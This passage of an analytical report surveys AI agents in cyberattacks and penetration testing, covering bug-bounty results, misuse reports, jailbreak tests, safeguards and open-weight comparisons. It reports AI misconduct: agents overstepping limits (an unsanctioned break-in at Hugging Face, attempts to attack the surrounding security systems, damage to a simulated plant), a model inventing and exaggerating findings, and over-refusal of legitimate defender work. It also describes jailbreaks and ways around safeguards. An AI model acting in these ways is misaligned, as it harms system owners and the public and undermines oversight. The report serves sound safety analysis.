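Bug bounties offer a much larger sample of live systems. In a bug bounty programme, an organisation invites outsiders to test its products under published rules and usually pays for valid reports. HackerOne runs such programmes for other organisations and ranks the participants. In 2025, an automated penetration tester from the startup XBOW reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), an announcement by the startup, reports that the tester also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter.

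XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the company's own account of about 1,060 submissions.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| The owner fixed the flaw | 130 |
| The owner acknowledged the flaw | 303 |
| Somebody had already reported it | 208 |
| The owner classed the report as informative only | 209 |
| The report did not apply | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Owners had reached a decision on 886 of these reports and accepted 433, or 49%. Counting the duplicates as accepted, since most were presumably real flaws, raises the share to 72%. XBOW's claim that owners confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue is inconsistent with its own numbers.

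These rates also don't measure how often the agent was right without help. XBOW tested each suspected flaw with programs it calls validators. For cross-site scripting, for example, a validator opened the page in a browser and checked whether the planted code ran. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work at XBOW, as saying there are "good reasons not to trust language models" that report a vulnerability. XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The company does not say how many findings the validators or reviewers rejected, which would be the best measure of the agent's own accuracy.

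People also helped to choose the targets. XBOW used language models and some manual work to interpret each programme's rules, then ranked the websites by how promising they looked. One programme still removed XBOW under its ban on automatic scanners.

Prins writes in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that the ranking is based on reputation, which accumulates with successful reports. A system that can test thousands of websites at once therefore has a great advantage over a person who spends a month on one difficult flaw. Most of the 303 acknowledged reports went to disclosure programmes, which usually don't pay, so XBOW probably faced less competition there from people who hunt flaws for a living. First place shows that the system could find many flaws that programmes would accept, across a wide variety of real websites, but it doesn't support Waisman's broader claim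 that AI can perform "at the highest level of security research".

HackerOne later separated individuals from companies and other groups in its ranking. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, Prins says that automated systems do well on flaws with predictable behaviour, such as cross-site scripting, and that individuals still find most of the flaws with a high impact on businesses. HackerOne has an interest in this conclusion because it sells access to those individuals. The interview also predates the large improvements of 2026. HackerOne publishes separate measures of how often a researcher's reports are valid and how severe the flaws are. An owner choosing a tester would find either measure more useful than the overall ranking.

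### What maintainers received in 2026

Some of the best independent evidence comes from the maintainers of the data-transfer program curl, who have no agent to sell and publish their decisions. They work on source code, however, so their experience is of little use for judging attacks on running networks. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, used to estimate that one security report in six was a real vulnerability. In a talk covered by the technology news site LWN, he put the figure at one in 20 or 30 and blamed worthless reports written with AI. He thought people were sending them because curl was then offering between $500 and $10,000 for a vulnerability. The project ended its bounty on 1 February 2026.

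Two months later, almost every report had come to involve AI, but the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog. Ending the bounty may have driven away some careless reporters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects reported the same trend in an informal poll. Better models are probably the main reason.

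The improvement did not make the maintainers' work easier. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). If about 15% of reports are vulnerabilities in both years, then both the real flaws and the reports that maintainers must read and reject have increased four- to fivefold. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to rest.

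Even experts using the best models report many issues that the maintainers don't consider vulnerabilities. In June, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, described a week-long review by a professional security engineer who was presumably using OpenAI's models. The review found 22 issues, and the project had so far confirmed one as a vulnerability. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found no real problem in the other four. The model was therefore much better at finding faults than at judging whether they were security risks.

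Larger organisations have had trouble too. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, reports that Apple limited the number of open reports after unchecked AI findings flooded its queue. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, describes similar complaints that led to a freeze in Google's programme. Curl's experience suggests that not every programme has this problem, and a company that pays well is likely to attract more people who submit a model's output without reading it.

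The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* cites HackerOne's own count of 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, with about a quarter of them valid and exploitable. The count includes reports from both people and AI. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) compares AI-generated reproducers, which are pieces of code meant to demonstrate a bug, with other reproducers. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated ones and 5.1% of the others. Most of the AI-generated ones were acceptable, but maintainers had to check them all to find out which.

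Valid reports can also arrive faster than volunteers can fix the flaws. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped accepting submissions in spring 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as explaining that AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and repairing them. The programme had spent 80% of its money on discoveries and 20% on repairs.

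### How to score a test without a flag

When a test has no flag to show whether an agent succeeded, an evaluator has to decide whether each reported flaw is real, whether two reports describe the same flaw, and how much the agent missed. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for making these judgements and tests it on three practice applications.

Experts first list the flaws they know about. A language model compares each of the agent's findings with the list and may match a finding to several entries if the description is vague. An algorithm then pairs findings with entries so that each entry counts at most once. Other findings that match an already paired entry count as duplicates, and findings that match nothing count as false positives. Experts review the unmatched findings from time to time, add any real flaws to the list, and recalculate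 everyone's scores.

Suppose the list has ten flaws and an agent submits eight reports. Five match different entries, one is a duplicate and two match nothing. The agent's precision, the share of its distinct findings that are real, is 5/7, or 71%. Its recall, the share of the known flaws that it found, is 5/10, or 50%. If an expert then confirms that one of the unmatched findings is real, the list grows to 11 flaws, and precision rises to 6/7 (86%) and recall to 6/11 (55%), although the agent has done nothing new. Its first scores were too low because the experts had missed a flaw.

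On a live system, nobody has a complete list of the flaws, so it is much harder to measure what share of them a tester found. The professionals in the ARTEMIS study found 49 distinct flaws between them, and most of these were each found by only one or two people. The best professional found 13, about a quarter of the total, and the network surely had other flaws that nobody found. An evaluator can therefore estimate precision by investigating every report, but can measure recall only against the flaws that other testers happened to find.

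Conde and colleagues tested Claude Code and two specialised systems, Strix and PentAGI, three times on each of their applications, which together had 108 known flaws. No system found all the flaws in a single run. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the best overall results and was the fastest and cheapest. Its precision was 81%, so an owner who received 100 distinct findings would have to rule out about 19 false ones. Strix with the same model was more precise but missed more flaws.

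The researchers also combined each system's three runs, as the target's owner might after repeated tests. Strix with Sonnet nearly doubled its recall because its runs found different flaws, and it stayed precise. PentAGI with the same model accumulated so many false positives that its combined score was worse than its average for a single run. On a live system, no flag proves which attempt worked, so somebody has to check the findings from every run, including the false ones.

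No formula fully captures what a finding is worth to the software's owner. Conde and colleagues give a critical flaw about 17 times as many points as a low-severity one, while Lin and colleagues give it four times as many in their severity score. A finding's value also depends on what the owner asked for. XBOW says that many of its 209 "informative" reports concerned other companies' software or types of flaw that a programme had excluded, though those flaws may have been real.

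### The risk of causing damage

An agent that finds every flaw can still be unacceptable to a system's owner if it takes down a service during the test. Even routine scanning can overload a machine. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho tested four models on a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant, with 30 minutes for each. A program checked every 20 seconds whether the system still worked for a normal user.

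Claude Haiku found eight of the plant's ten known flaws, more than any other model. But the plant passed only 17% of the checks during Claude Haiku's run, and the model once put the equipment into an unsafe state. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found eight of the website's 11 flaws and kept the site running, but it retrieved personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats, when a tester needs only a few records to prove that such a flaw exists. The other two models did no measurable damage and found almost nothing.

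Eight runs of small models cannot establish how common such damage is, but they show why a tester should not be judged only by the number of flaws it finds. Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the agreed scope or disrupt the university's network. However, someone watched each agent and could kill its process, shut down its machine or cut its connection, so this result is evidence only about supervised agents.

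## Reports of use by criminals and states

In authorised tests, researchers can see everything an agent does. When criminals or spies use an agent, the public learns about it from misuse reports, in which a model developer, security firm or government describes attacks it has discovered. Outsiders usually can't check the evidence behind these reports.

The evidence in these reports depends on who wrote them. A developer has logs of what people asked its model to do and how the model responded, but may not know whether an attack worked or what other tools the attackers used. A security firm may find files that attackers left on a server, but must work out which parts came from a model. A government can ask victims what was stolen, but may have reasons not to publish the answer.

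A well-supported report can show that an attack happened and that the attackers used a model, but not how common such attacks are, because reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed and chose to describe. If a developer bans twice as many accounts as the year before, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become better at spotting it. The model's contribution is also hard to measure, since nobody can watch the same criminals attempt the same attack without it. Publishers of these reports have their own interests. A report of misuse embarrasses a developer whose safeguards failed, but it also advertises the model's abilities, and security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe.

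### Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

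According to Anthropic, Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote and used exploits, moved through networks with stolen login details, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take.

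Anthropic attributes 80–90% of the effort to Claude and 10–20% to people, but doesn't explain how it calculated those shares. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a stolen database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If the longer reviews went with the longer runs, people accounted for only about 3–5% of the time, so Anthropic may have counted something other than time. Either way, the share of work is a poor measure of who was in charge, because people made the decision to break in during those few minutes.

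The main evidence that Claude worked independently is its speed. At its busiest, the group's system made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which rules out a person typing each one. The speed doesn't show how many of the decisions Claude made, since ordinary software around it tracked the attack and moved it from one stage to the next.

Anthropic describes the attackers as well resourced and professionally coordinated. They had built their own harness, mostly around publicly available security tools. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale, but this case is poor evidence for that because the attackers were skilled.

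Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS made similar mistakes on the university network, so the problem does not seem to have been limited to the spies' system.

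### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic named no victims in the 2025 report and did not explain why it attributed the campaign to China. It also published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. It shared information with the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the account, but the public could not.

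Trend Micro, a security company, was tracking a group that used an AI agent to help compromise six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. When somebody else published a detailed report, Trend Micro could use the indicators in it to confirm that it described the same group.

Complaints about unverifiable claims continued after Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out in September. The National (2026) quoted an X user who objected that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it uncritically. The objection was only partly fair by then. The new report included snippets of malicious code and of the attackers' prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Anthropic also published network addresses and domain names for several groups, and Microsoft had independently described one group's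 methods in July.

This material is the closest Anthropic has come to a reply, and it gives other defenders something to investigate. Outsiders still can't use it to determine how much of the work Claude did, because only Anthropic has the full logs. The extra detail is also about later attacks, so it doesn't help confirm the 2025 campaign.

### Low-skilled criminals with commercial models

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) draws on files that Amazon's investigators found on a publicly accessible server, where the attackers had stored their plans, source code and data about their victims. The files came from a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attackers got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which organisations use to protect their networks, in over 55 countries.

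The group used at least two commercial language models. According to AWS, the models wrote tools, planned attacks and suggested next steps, and the criminals then ran the attacks with the resulting scripts and well-known security software. The models therefore mainly supported the attacks, whereas Claude had carried out attacks itself in the 2025 campaign. Some of the plans contained prioritised task trees, similar to PentestGPT's, and referred to academic research on attack agents. AWS takes this as a sign that the criminals follow the research, although a model could have added the references without being asked.

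AWS rates the group's own skill as low to medium. The group could not repair failed exploits and struggled when a network differed from the plan. It still gained control of several organisations' Active Directory systems and targeted their backups, which attackers often do before deploying ransomware.

They got in through weak passwords on internet-accessible devices that required no second proof of identity. AWS saw no sign that they had exploited a flaw in the devices. Inside the networks, their own notes recorded repeated failures against patched software. They described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected", and they generally moved on when they met better defences.

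AWS believes that an operation of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the many custom tools, which a small group would have needed a long time to write. It is less convincing for the break-ins, because criminals used software to guess passwords in bulk before language models existed. The case is good evidence that models can make unskilled criminals more productive, but not that models can turn such criminals into experts.

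### Spies, extortionists, students and a hacktivist

Anthropic's September report covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of the cases show how widely the attackers and their use of Claude varied. (A hacktivist is someone who breaks into computers for a political cause.)

| Attackers | What Claude did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Spies linked to Russia | Carried out parts of intrusions while a person chose each target | More than 20 organisations targeted, and over 300,000 identity records stolen from one of them |
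| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Did nearly all the work in one large theft | Data taken from about 200 customers of a software provider |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for new flaws and possible targets unattended, and helped with intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted, with data taken from at least two |
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Managed several agents that looked for weaknesses, and helped develop an exploit | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

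These cases only weakly support Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The spies and the extortionists belonged to groups already known for serious attacks. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The hacktivist is the best example, since one person did what would once have taken a team, but Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled that person was beforehand. The evidence that small groups can now do more work is much stronger than the evidence that they need no expertise.

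The most autonomous attacks were not always the most harmful. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Even when agents worked by themselves for hours or days, people usually still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

Attackers have also started to check their agents' claims of success. Another Russian-speaking criminal had a system that retested the agents' findings before adding them to a report, much as XBOW uses validators. The false claims in the 2025 campaign may therefore have been a temporary obstacle.

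Some of these groups did not pay for the model. The hacktivist worked for about a month using stolen API keys, which are codes that give a customer's programs access to a model. The customer is charged for the model use, which appears under the customer's name in the developer's records. So the model fees in published tests may overstate what an attack costs a criminal, and a developer that detects the misuse may at first suspect the customer.

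### The attack on Taiwan

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli company Dream published an account of AI agents attacking an unnamed Asian government. The *Financial Times* identified the target as Taiwan, and the next day Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), the ministry's monitoring unit had detected the attack in July, and a government institute had been issuing warnings since 20 July.

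CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports Dream's claim that a system of up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records in four days. Dream's Amir Becker said that the system looked for new techniques when something blocked it. If Dream's account is accurate, a model largely ran the intrusion and could recover from failure much better than the agents of 2023.

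The ministry, however, said the hackers had used a "hybrid" approach that combined manual work with agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. CNN reported that experts believed the attack was the first known fully autonomous one on government agencies. The two descriptions may refer to different parts of the operation, since a person could have set up the attack before agents chose their own next steps for four days. Dream and the experts interpret the attack as fully autonomous, but the government has not confirmed this.

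Dream recovered what it calls the agents' "complete operational workspace" and based its account on that data. It declined to share the data with Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The ministry separately confirmed that an attack took place and involved agents, but it did not confirm Dream's figures for stolen accounts and records.

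The extent of the break-in is also unclear. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the campaign "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Reuters reported only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for vulnerabilities. Agents can scan an organisation's systems without getting inside them, so the number of organisations reached is a poor measure of the damage.

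Neither Dream nor the ministry said who was responsible. Internal documents in simplified Chinese led some experts to suspect a link to China, but language is weak evidence of government involvement. Cris Thomas, a security researcher who was not part of the investigation, told Reuters that there was "a capable operator in charge" who had chosen the targets and set the objective. His inference is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the operator's skill the agents replaced.

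Similar reports have continued. In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described one operator who used 12 agents to target organisations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries.

### What most banned users asked for

Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers misuse more broadly, using data on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement. So most of these users wanted help with preparation, even though 80% of them were using Claude Code, which can carry out commands itself.

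Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample is not representative even of the accounts that Anthropic banned. It also leaves out everyone who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They interpret this as a shift towards more dangerous use, and the accounts did include more work inside networks the attackers had already entered. But the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score adds the threat posed by the attacker, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm, so an account can score highly without a known victim.

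The attacker's skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. Unskilled users were therefore nearly as likely as experts to use Claude in ways that Anthropic found worrying, though they may not have been as successful. The number of attack techniques was also a poor predictor of risk. The 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several accounts rated low risk had used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the spies' harness, which joined the techniques into complete attacks.

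### Whether attackers succeed mainly against weak defences

The AWS case closely matches AISI's results from the spring of 2026, when the best models could complete The Last Ones, a weakly defended network. The criminals succeeded where owners had neglected basic precautions and mostly failed elsewhere. Anthropic likewise says the attacks in its September report relied on familiar problems such as stolen passwords, missing updates and exposed services. The Russian-speaking criminal whose system retested its findings attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen attempts to reach it all failed.

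Some of the cases involved new flaws. The group that included the students found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, against at least four victims. Anthropic says that no operation depended on an entirely new technique, which may be true of the general methods. But a new flaw of a familiar type can still let an attacker into a system whose owner has installed every update.

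The reports may also make good defences seem more reliable than they are. Almost any system looks poorly defended after someone has broken into it, and an attacker who quietly breaks into a well-protected network is less likely to appear in a report. Most published accounts give too little detail about the victims' defences to compare them with those of a simulated network.

Another reason for caution is that the cases mostly show what attackers did with weaker models than the ones that defeated Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network. None of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and OpenAI did not release GPT-6 Astra until that month. The criminals in the AWS case gave up on well-protected systems because neither they nor their models could get any further. Criminals with a model that can defeat a hardened network would have less reason to give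 up, at least where nobody responds to the attack.

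## Tests of refusals, restricted access and open-weight models

Most of the criminals in these reports used weaker models than GPT-6 Astra. Whether future criminals can use a model like Astra depends partly on its safeguards, which capability scores usually leave out. Evaluators often switch safeguards off so that refusals aren't mistaken for a lack of skill, as AISI did for Zero Energy. OpenAI's published exploit-writing scores for Astra reflect the access it gives approved security workers, not the settings everyone else gets. Such scores can be far higher than an ordinary user could obtain.

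Testing agents without safeguards can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it.

### The layers of protection

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests that break the company's rules. Separate programs called filters read conversations as they happen. A fast filter flags those about cybersecurity, and a slower one checks whether a response is too dangerous and can block it. For some higher-risk uses, another filter looks for warning signs in the model's internal calculations and can pause an answer partway through.

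Monitoring checks a user's past activity for misuse. If an account seems suspicious, OpenAI can ban it or apply stricter rules, under which Astra refuses most requests that could help with either attack or defence. A test of the model's refusals therefore covers only one of these safeguards.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate measures

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to help with something it should refuse. OpenAI ran a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks on several models, with the filters and other outside safeguards switched off. Astra refused 91.5% of them (95% confidence interval 88–94%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (54–64%), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

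The prompts explain part of the gap. Other AI models wrote them to get past earlier GPT models, so we would expect Sol to do badly. OpenAI warns that the older models' rates do not represent ordinary use. Astra's rate is more informative because half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

The 91.5% figure doesn't measure the chance that a determined attacker will fail, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts make detection by monitoring more likely, so the true figure could be higher or lower. OpenAI also ran a harder test in which attacking models adjusted to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra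 did better than earlier models on this test too.

The rate also doesn't show how much harm the failures could do. An answer with a few general hints and one with a working exploit might both count as failures, though only the exploit would get an attacker into a computer.

A model that refused every request would score 100%, so a high refusal rate does not prove good judgement. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-6 family, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI suggests that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

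Tests of the whole system are better evidence about what a criminal could obtain. OpenAI hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks that unlocked prohibited help without making the model much less capable. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. That search had advantages outsiders lack, including access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. OpenAI still thinks some jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request will probably always exist, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

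### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's own set of rules for dangerous capabilities. It rates a model's cybersecurity ability "High" if, for example, the model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. GPT-5.6 Sol has this rating. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it meets either of two criteria:

- It can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
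- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it gave Astra the Critical rating, the first model to receive it, and released the model two days later.

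The rating delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it. Under the framework, OpenAI may release a Critical model once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged whether the safeguards were sufficient.

The published evidence for the first criterion is somewhat limited. The criterion requires success against "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI's experts described only two successes, and Irregular saw none against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's decision still seems right, because wrongly rating a model Critical causes some delay and inconvenience, while the opposite mistake could be much worse. Astra's later success on Zero Energy also fits the second criterion fairly well, although nobody was defending that network.

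At this level, OpenAI requires protection against the model itself as well as against malicious users. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard ExploitGym task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added that not observing failures does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings.

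### Access for approved security workers

A penetration tester and a criminal may send a model the same request. The model usually can't check whether the target's owner has given permission, so developers try to verify who the user is. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak programme, which it expanded in August 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer restrictions. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

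The system card shows how much Daybreak Blue changes what a user can get. The table gives the share of requests each model completed.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary access | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

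Astra is much better than Sol at writing exploits but would be slightly less likely to give one to an ordinary user who asked.

Some requests are still not allowed with Daybreak Blue access. In a separate test of advanced attack techniques, Astra completed 3.5% of requests with this access and Sol 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Its advantage comes largely from refusing fewer requests. It did better than Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns.

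Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and make legal declarations. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in. The key is a sensible precaution because a thief who took over an approved account would also get the less restricted model, and criminals have already used stolen API keys.

Many organisations will get help from OpenAI's cyber models only indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that security companies such as Cisco and Accenture can use the models on behalf of their customers, who don't receive access themselves. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support, which it intends defenders to use within six months.

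Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security workers, and it initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. CyberScoop describes Daybreak as a more open but still carefully controlled alternative to that approach.

### What refusals cost defenders and researchers

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate work. Even with the filters off, Sol would refuse some requests to test live systems, which is a large part of a penetration tester's job. When OpenAI released Astra, it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and warned that they might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

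Refusals affect attackers and defenders differently. A criminal who gets one can try another model, including one that refuses nothing. A defender may be able to do the same, but some employers allow only certain products, and a company responding to a break-in can't wait for approval. Large security firms can also prove their credentials more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small program. OpenAI itself says too many defenders still lack access.

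Refusals also distort research. They kept OpenAI's reasoning models out of the Incalmo tests and Claude Code out of the comparison with ARTEMIS. A low score or missing result for a closed model may reflect its safeguards rather than its ability. Developers can switch off those safeguards for their own tests, so outsiders often depend on developers for the best estimates of what the models can do.

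### Kimi K3 and the distance to closed models

Most of these controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that when people run their own copies, the developer can no longer monitor them, ban their accounts or withdraw the model. Trained refusals remain, but people with the weights can often remove them.

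Governments therefore try to find out what such models can do before release. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. They compared it with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, and with the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The American models' average score in the first row of the table comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

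| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run the model's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it access and told it to.

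The 0-to-20 result makes the gap look larger than it was, because leading models had only recently begun to run their own code on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026, had also scored 0 in Lee and Brumley's standard harness. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By that measure, Kimi K3 was about five months behind.

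AISI's own study reached a similar estimate for slightly older models. It put GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind comparable closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up for them. It also warns that the estimate cannot show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

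Open-weight models were cheaper as well. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

All these comparisons measure the most each model can do. In the joint assessment, the institutes turned off the American models' outside safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The order may be reversed for someone without approved access, because a closed model that can write an excellent exploit but refuses is less useful to that person than a weaker model that tries.

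### Why another test found them nearly level

Open-weight models looked much better in research that Tarun Koyalwar presented at the security conference BSides in 2026. Underhill (2026) reports in *BSides 2026* that Koyalwar gave open-weight and closed models the same short instructions and had them attack 54 web applications without seeing the source code. The open-weight models solved 52 and the closed models solved 48. Kimi K3 was the best single open-weight model.

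These group totals count a target as solved if any model in the group solved it. They depend heavily on how many models a group contains and how much their successes overlap. If each model solved a random 60% of the targets, two models would together solve about 84% and five about 99%, even though no model in the larger group was any better. The totals therefore do not show that a typical open-weight model was as good as a typical closed one.

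The tasks also differed. Koyalwar found that models often recognised a familiar kind of web flaw from the application's behaviour and guessed correctly how to attack it. A model trained on a lot of text about common flaws can do well on such targets. Success on ExploitBench and The Last Ones depends much more on completing long chains of steps. Because 52 of the 54 web targets were solved, the web test also had almost no ability to show whether one group was better.

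AISI's results support this explanation. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed models on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones. AISI has few ranges, so it treats the second figure as weaker evidence.

The harness and scoring may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Identical instructions may suit some models better than others. Underhill doesn't say whether the closed models' safeguards were on, and a few refusals would be enough to explain a difference of four targets. Some models also got in using passwords or other material that the test had exposed by accident, and these still counted as successes.

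*Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) shows how a plain harness can understate the ability of models that people run on their own computers. McGrath gave six of these models two basic tools with very short descriptions and no system for managing memory, and treated the results as a lower bound. McGrath had already dropped three other models because they could not use the tools reliably. A model with that problem might score zero even if it knew how an attack worked.

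The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The best open-weight models can probably match closed ones on many familiar web flaws, but in July 2026 they were still months behind at writing difficult exploits and attacking whole networks.

### The argument over release

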